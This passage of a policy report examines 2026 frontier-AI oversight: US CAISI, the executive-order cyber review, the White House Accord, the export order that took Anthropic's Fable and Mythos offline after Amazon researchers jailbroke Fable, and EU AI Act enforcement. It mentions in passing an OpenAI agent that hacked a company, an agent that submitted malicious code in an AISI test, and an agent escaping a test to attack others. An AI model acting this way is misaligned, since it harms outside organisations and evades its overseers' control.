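| Burns lost his job because of the dispute with Anthropic | Unnamed officials' opinion |
| The White House told CAISI to stop publishing | Unnamed people familiar with the matter, though Congress has asked about the missing reports |
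| CAISI has continued to test models | Unnamed sources in two separate news reports |
| CAISI staff report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials; the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI |
| CAISI has a new name | NIST's own website |

According to Transformer, CAISI had little influence over the summer's most important decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's most capable models days before the government forced them offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the models' capabilities. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders then fought over the decision, apparently giving little weight to the test results.

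Transformer also noticed that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is weaker evidence, because CAISI can test in classified settings and may have reported its findings privately. In 2025 OpenAI credited both institutes with useful work on its safeguards.

### The review under Executive Order 14409

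The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model's apparent ability to find weaknesses in the world's software. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*.

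The president signed a revised executive order on 2 June. The draft he rejected would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes a review that works like this:

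1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) create a classified benchmark, which is a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also set a threshold. A model that passes it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
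3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government must meet conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

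Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The order does not set how long those partners should have the model before everyone else. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could presumably offer a week. If the tests went badly, officials could ask the company to wait, but the order would not let them require it.

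The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or an agent that ignored its instructions, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but the order does not mention CAISI. It gives NIST only a consulting role, through the commerce secretary, whom the May draft had left out of the process. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials complained that the order assigned a new group work CAISI was already doing.

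The last clause of the order's section on new models rules out using the section to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Other parts of the order deal with cyber defence, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

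### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to prepare the benchmark and a framework explaining how developers could take part. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, attended a closed meeting at the White House, according to 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The participants discussed whether they needed another meeting to settle the details, so the framework may not have been quite as finished as the White House claimed.

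OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans, who said the companies had not seen details of the finished version before the meeting. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. That seems likely, because the agencies had only two months and CAISI already had arrangements with the main companies. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

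The framework exempts open-weight models, at least for now. Two people who attended the August meeting said that Trump's advisers had told the companies about the exemption, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. This is a serious gap because testing before release matters more for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them. AISI estimated this year that two such models were only months behind the closed ones. If that lag persists, hacking abilities that lead to a government review of a closed model could be available for anyone to download within a year, without any review.

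There appears to be no public list of the developers that have joined or the models that have been reviewed. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. The closest public example came in late June, before the framework existed. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials approved each partner, according to 高. This gave the government more control than the order describes, in which the developer and officials choose partners together.

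### Should the standards be secret?

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models will escape review, and if it is too low, officials will waste time on harmless ones. The objection is fair. Although the order divides the design work among three agencies, the NSA probably knows the most about hacking, and its director makes the final decision.

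Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about deliberate abuse. He told CBN that the government could use the NSA's discretion against companies it is fighting with, such as Anthropic. Overall, though, he considered the order a step in the right direction.

Liu suggests letting federally funded research centres assess the standards. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the non-profit MITRE, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' assessments would add time and cost, but could well catch technical errors. They would do less to address Londoño's worry, because the centres depend on government contracts and would find it hard to resist political pressure.

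There is a good argument for keeping the tests themselves secret. If the tasks became public, developers could train their models on them, perhaps by accident, which would raise scores even if the models had not become better at hacking in general. Attackers might also learn which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous.

This argument does not apply to the procedure, because a company needs to know how to submit a model, how long officials will take to reply and who will have access to it. A White House official said that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, according to tportal. Semafor pointed out that companies that missed the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing what the framework contains. The government could keep the tasks classified and publish everything else, which seems clearly better. Before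 the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking which standards it used to evaluate models.

The order also lacks criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) noted. The choice matters because a bank that gets a model early can look for holes in its own software before attackers have the same tool, while a rival bank has to wait. Elsewhere the order promises help to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but these organisations have less influence in Washington than large companies do. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Publishing them seems unlikely to help an attacker.

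### Is the review really voluntary?

The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the government has too little time. It also notes that storing sensitive information about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract spies and criminals. That risk alone might reasonably make a developer hesitate to take part.

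The White House says it is not overseeing all new models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". As in Britain, voluntary terms also have practical advantages, because companies may share more and officials can change the tests quickly.

But two of the most important companies have asked for stricter rules. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Anthropic also supports mandatory tests and wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Neither company seems likely to stop cooperating just because testing became compulsory. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are more of a concern, since they have opposed early restrictions on models.

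OpenAI's position may also serve its own interests. The Decoder suggests that compulsory reviews would favour large companies that can afford them, and might shut cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. This is a reason to limit a testing law to the most capable models and to keep the tests cheap for developers, but it doesn't show whether such a law would improve safety.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubts that companies have much choice even now. She argues that a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security. The treatment of Anthropic in June makes this plausible. If she is right, companies face some of the pressure of a licensing system without the published rules and appeals that usually come with one. The order gives companies no rights they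 could enforce in court.

These criticisms are more compatible than they seem. The government can put heavy pressure on a company over a model that alarms it, but it has no reliable way to find out about a model that a developer keeps to itself. A law requiring developers to submit their most capable models, with a published procedure and a right of appeal, would deal with both problems.

### The White House Accord

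On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign.

The companies promised four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full. First, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This monitoring covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that its models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will check that these controls work. Third, an independent external auditor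 or evaluator will also assess them. Fourth, an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure any problems are fixed.

The Accord covers more risks than the review under the executive order. It also applies to models in training, which matters because several of this year's agent incidents happened during testing. If the companies keep their promises, it could prevent some harm that a test of hacking ability just before release would miss.

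The government has no defined role in checking whether the companies keep their promises. The Accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It leaves the companies to work out standards together at regular meetings. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and could look for another if it finds the first too strict. None of the four promises requires a company to publish the auditor's report or send it to the government. If the auditor found a serious fault, the board committee would have to get it fixed, but the public might never hear about it.

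Trump called the commitments "morally binding". In November the Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if companies are also setting up internal evaluations and hiring outside firms. Probably the best answer is that government testers can use classified information, put rival companies' models through the same tests, and keep testing when a company wants them to stop. At present they can keep testing against a company's wishes only if the model is open-weight or has been publicly released.

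The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops. Even a short law could add a lot, for example by requiring companies to give the auditors' reports to CAISI and letting officials reject auditors that aren't independent.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up on 4 October, is responsible for following up the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Trump said that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to send him its recommendations, until about 1 February 2027.

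The White House released little about how the task force would work, so most details come from press reports about its charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members. The task force's report is supposed to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the risks of excessive regulation.

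At its first meeting, in mid-October, the group asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control of models and accountability for them. Clayton told CNBC that the meeting had also produced "a protocol and path" for carrying out the Accord, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). He did not explain how officials would know whether a company was keeping its promises.

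Clayton has been more specific about reporting incidents. The task force is considering whether to make developers tell the government when their systems cause harm, and its reported charter mentions security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says Americans want to know that the government is "requiring" companies to address harms, though for now the government mostly does not require this. The task force can only recommend a reporting rule, which would need a new law from Congress or an existing law that the president could use. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial production, to impose the reporting requirement that Trump later cancelled.

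Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge treats model safety as a matter of national security. He said this brings secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. Ferguson's role is some evidence against this, since the FTC enforces consumer-protection law. Still, the unpublished framework and the administration's handling of CAISI give Toh good reason to worry about secrecy.

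Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and fellow Democrat Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce real protections or just good publicity. Trahan's point applies to everything the administration has set up this year. The executive order, the Accord and the task force have no statute of their own, so Trump or a later president could drop all three without asking Congress.

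## Can a government make a developer withdraw a model?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline three days after their release. It used export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of goods and technical knowledge abroad. The National Law Review called this the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model. The models were unavailable for about 18 days. No court has ruled on whether the order was legal.

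### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

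On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 pm call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 pm. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

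Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. He did not order a shutdown. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, and it may not know the identity of the many people who use a model through another company's software. The order took effect immediately, so the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, which officials had asked it to do a few hours earlier.

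Over the next two weeks Anthropic's staff held almost daily talks with the government. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Such a list is much easier to enforce than a rule about nationality. Every organisation on it was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so cyber defenders in allied countries still had no access. Fable 5 stayed offline even though it had the stronger safeguards, perhaps because anyone could sign up for it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

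### The terms of the return

Anthropic had to change the product first. It trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5 passes these to an older model.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit against the order. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own, longer list includes giving officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security and to the safeguards on those models, telling officials about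 significant jailbreaks, and contributing staff and computing power to joint research.

The terms of the commitments are still secret. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Much of what Anthropic promised resembles the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, but the company can hardly treat it as optional while the licence requirement could return. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have Mythos 5.

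### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without public consultation. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. In this case Lutnick relied on a rule about technology that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

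Export law covers knowledge as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a firm in Seattle shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer there on a work visa, the law treats this as sending the designs to India. The firm could show them to an American citizen or a lawful permanent resident without a licence.

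It is much less clear what a company exports when someone uses a model on the company's own servers. The weights fit the rules best, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes that those employees might include some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

The model's answers might also count as "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for building a cyber weapon could fall under that definition. But most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with weapons, and Lutnick did not name any controlled item that its answers would help someone make.

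Lutnick restricted access to the models themselves. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

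The government's best reply is probably that remote users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. An essay in the Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, compares distillation to partly reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code despite that risk. This seems the better reading of the existing rules, although judges are often reluctant to overrule the government on national security.

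The order's worldwide reach is another weak point. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so BIS could rely on the same legal theory again.

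### How serious was the flaw?

The government has never published its evidence. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Other officials called the export controls a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

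Anthropic says Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could have used another model.

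Anthropic also warned on 12 June that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Merve Gül Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). That would be true if any jailbreak were enough to ban a model, since AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. However, an administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos and so did not threaten national security.

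The two sides were therefore partly arguing about different things. Anthropic looked at what the jailbreak had produced, and the official looked at what the model could do without its safeguards. A small gap in the safeguards matters more if the model is more dangerous. Tests on weaker models cannot settle the important question, which is whether someone could have extended Amazon's method to get much more out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders have only its word for this.

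Some security experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and was given Amazon's report by Anthropic, read it and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions ordinary defenders ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line". More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, though it is unclear how many had seen the evidence. But an export lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* found the government's case persuasive.

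Anthropic says CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI does not seem to have published this view. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because Lutnick banned the model while the old safeguards were in place.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI does this kind of assessment for the department. But less than a day passed between Amazon's call and Lutnick's letter, so officials had very little time to examine the jailbreak, though they may have relied on earlier tests of the model.

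Outsiders can be fairly sure of the main events and of what Lutnick wrote, because journalists have seen his letters. They also know enough to see that the procedure was poor, but not enough to judge the technical case for the ban. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked to see the technical evaluations, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had held other models to the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the ban lifted.

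The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what the jailbreak produced, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. It is also impossible to tell how much politics affected the decision. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order.

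### What a statute would change

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (Gulf News, *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*). Amodei had called for such a power a few days before the ban, and had also asked for protection against political favouritism. The ban differed from what he had asked for mostly in procedure.

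| | The June 2026 order | A statutory power with criteria, reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A national-security risk, with no public threshold | A published test that developers can apply in advance |
| Evidence | Secret | Written reasons, with any classified parts kept back |
| Developers covered | One | All those with comparable models |
| Time to respond | 90 minutes before the letter, according to Anthropic's side | A set period, or a prompt hearing after an emergency order |
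| End of the order | At the commerce secretary's discretion | When the developer meets stated conditions |
| Challenge | A lawsuit over whether export law applies at all | An appeal on the facts as well as the law |

The June order's main advantage was its speed. If a released model could help attackers shut down a power grid, the government could not wait months for a hearing. But a statute could also let officials suspend a model at once, while requiring them to give reasons within a few days and ending the suspension automatically unless an independent body renewed it.

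Writing the criteria would be harder. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little work they require, and how easily other people could find them. It is developing the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Developers shouldn't have the final say on how serious the flaws in their own models are, but these are sensible questions, and a regulator could have asked both sides to answer them in June. Anthropic's published tests mainly address the comparison with existing tools.

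Secret orders can also affect companies that never receive them. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the June letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would now be afraid to cross the White House. That fear might make developers more careful, but it might also make them less willing to let outsiders look for jailbreaks, since a single report could lead to a product being withdrawn.

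In July two members of Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, order developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. This could help with an out-of-control agent, but it would have made little difference in June, when Anthropic switched both models off within hours and the dispute was over whether it should have to.

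By early autumn 2026 there was no public sign that BIS had issued a second order of this kind. Its letters are private, so it may have sent others, but customers would have noticed if another popular model had disappeared. The government has also got what it wanted without an order, as when OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6, calling this a "short-term step". At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

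## What can the European Union require, and what has it done so far?

The EU AI Act lets officials examine a frontier model without its developer's consent, a right that neither AISI nor CAISI has. They can also order the developer to reduce a risk, take the model off the European market or pay a fine. The European Commission holds these powers, and its AI Office does most of the enforcement work. Since the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission has sent questions to more than 30 companies. By early December it had not fined any of them under these rules, ordered changes to a model or confirmed a formal investigation.

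### Which models get the strictest rules

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harms that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

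Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the Act uses computing power as a rough substitute for capability. Article 51, on the European Commission's website, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

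Training takes about six operations per parameter (the model's weights) for each token, about two to process the token and about four to calculate how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 20% over the threshold.

Trained on 8 trillion tokens, the same model would need 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the 10^25 threshold. But the Act counts cumulative compute, including later training that improves the model before release, so using another 5% would put it above the threshold.

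Compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capability. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the compute estimate counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. The presumption does not apply to it, though it may be more capable than the smaller model above. The Commission can still designate such a model based on other criteria, such as its number of parameters, dataset size and number of users. It can also change the threshold.

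A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. They can argue that their model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The rules apply to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Open-weight models with systemic risk get no exemption, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This is an advantage over the American review, which excludes open-weight models.

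### The extra duties

Article 55 of the Act, which a Georgetown University database reproduces as AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires developers of these models to:

1. evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it;
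3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes;
4. protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attackers.

The Act does not set a score that a model must reach, and it leaves testing to the developer. It also defines a serious incident fairly narrowly, as an event that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses don't count, so a company probably would not have to report an attempt like the one in AISI's July test, in which a maintainer refused an agent's malicious code.

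### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice turns these duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter promises to write a framework stating in advance how much risk it will accept. For every model it must consider at least the harms listed above. If the risk is unacceptable, the company promises not to proceed with development or release until it has reduced the risk. It also sends the AI Office a report on each new model, describing the tests and explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent testers must usually evaluate the model too, unless it is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified testers.

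The code sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A company has two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Its measures to prevent theft include multi-factor authentication and strict control of accounts and devices, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

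The code's main weakness is that each company chooses its own level of acceptable risk, so two signatories could follow the code and still make opposite decisions about similar models. The AI Office can notice this by comparing their reports, but the public often can't, because signatories only have to publish summaries where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

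Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it in their own way. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in 2025, companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the developer made under the code. A large developer that signs probably benefits mainly from knowing roughly what the AI Office will ask for.

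The difference could matter in a dispute over outside testing. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention external experts, but the code does. A company that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

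### From a letter to a recall

The Commission's powers appear below roughly from least to most severe, though it does not have to use all the milder ones first.

| Power | What has to come first | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Nothing | More than 30 companies, from late August |
| Evaluation of the model | Inadequate information, or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
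| Order to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises serious, substantiated concern | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | A decision that this is necessary and appropriate | None |
| Fine | Formal proceedings and a chance for the developer to reply | None |

An information request must explain its legal basis, set a deadline and warn the company that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Mondaq explains that companies need not answer a "simple" request about some other AI systems. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for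 failing to comply with a request, so these letters seem to be mandatory despite their title.

If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose restrictions that would seriously interfere with the tests. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, which should help keep developers from learning the test questions.

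The Commission can hire independent experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it has to consider any contracts they had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but could make recruitment difficult, since many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with the companies that build them.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce it. Officials can discuss the problem with the company first, and if the company offers a solution, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. The company could be fined for breaking it, whereas there was no known fine for breaking the commitments Anthropic made to the US government in June.

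The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can act before opening formal proceedings if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. A ban would stop a developer from offering the model in the EU, but the developer could still run it in its own laboratory in California, and an agent there could break out of a test and attack a European company.

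The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

- For a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so the maximum is €600 million.
- For a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine becomes a larger share of turnover as turnover falls. For the company with €300 million, it is 5%.

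Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The developer can then see the documents behind the findings, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the most sensitive ones. It can also challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks having to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a one-time fine, which is plausible if its customers can easily switch to a rival.

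### What the AI Office has done since August

Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives Saturday 29 August, but that may be when the news came out, since Virkkunen posted about the letters on LinkedIn that weekend. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies, but refused to name them. Arab48 reported that some of the companies were Chinese.

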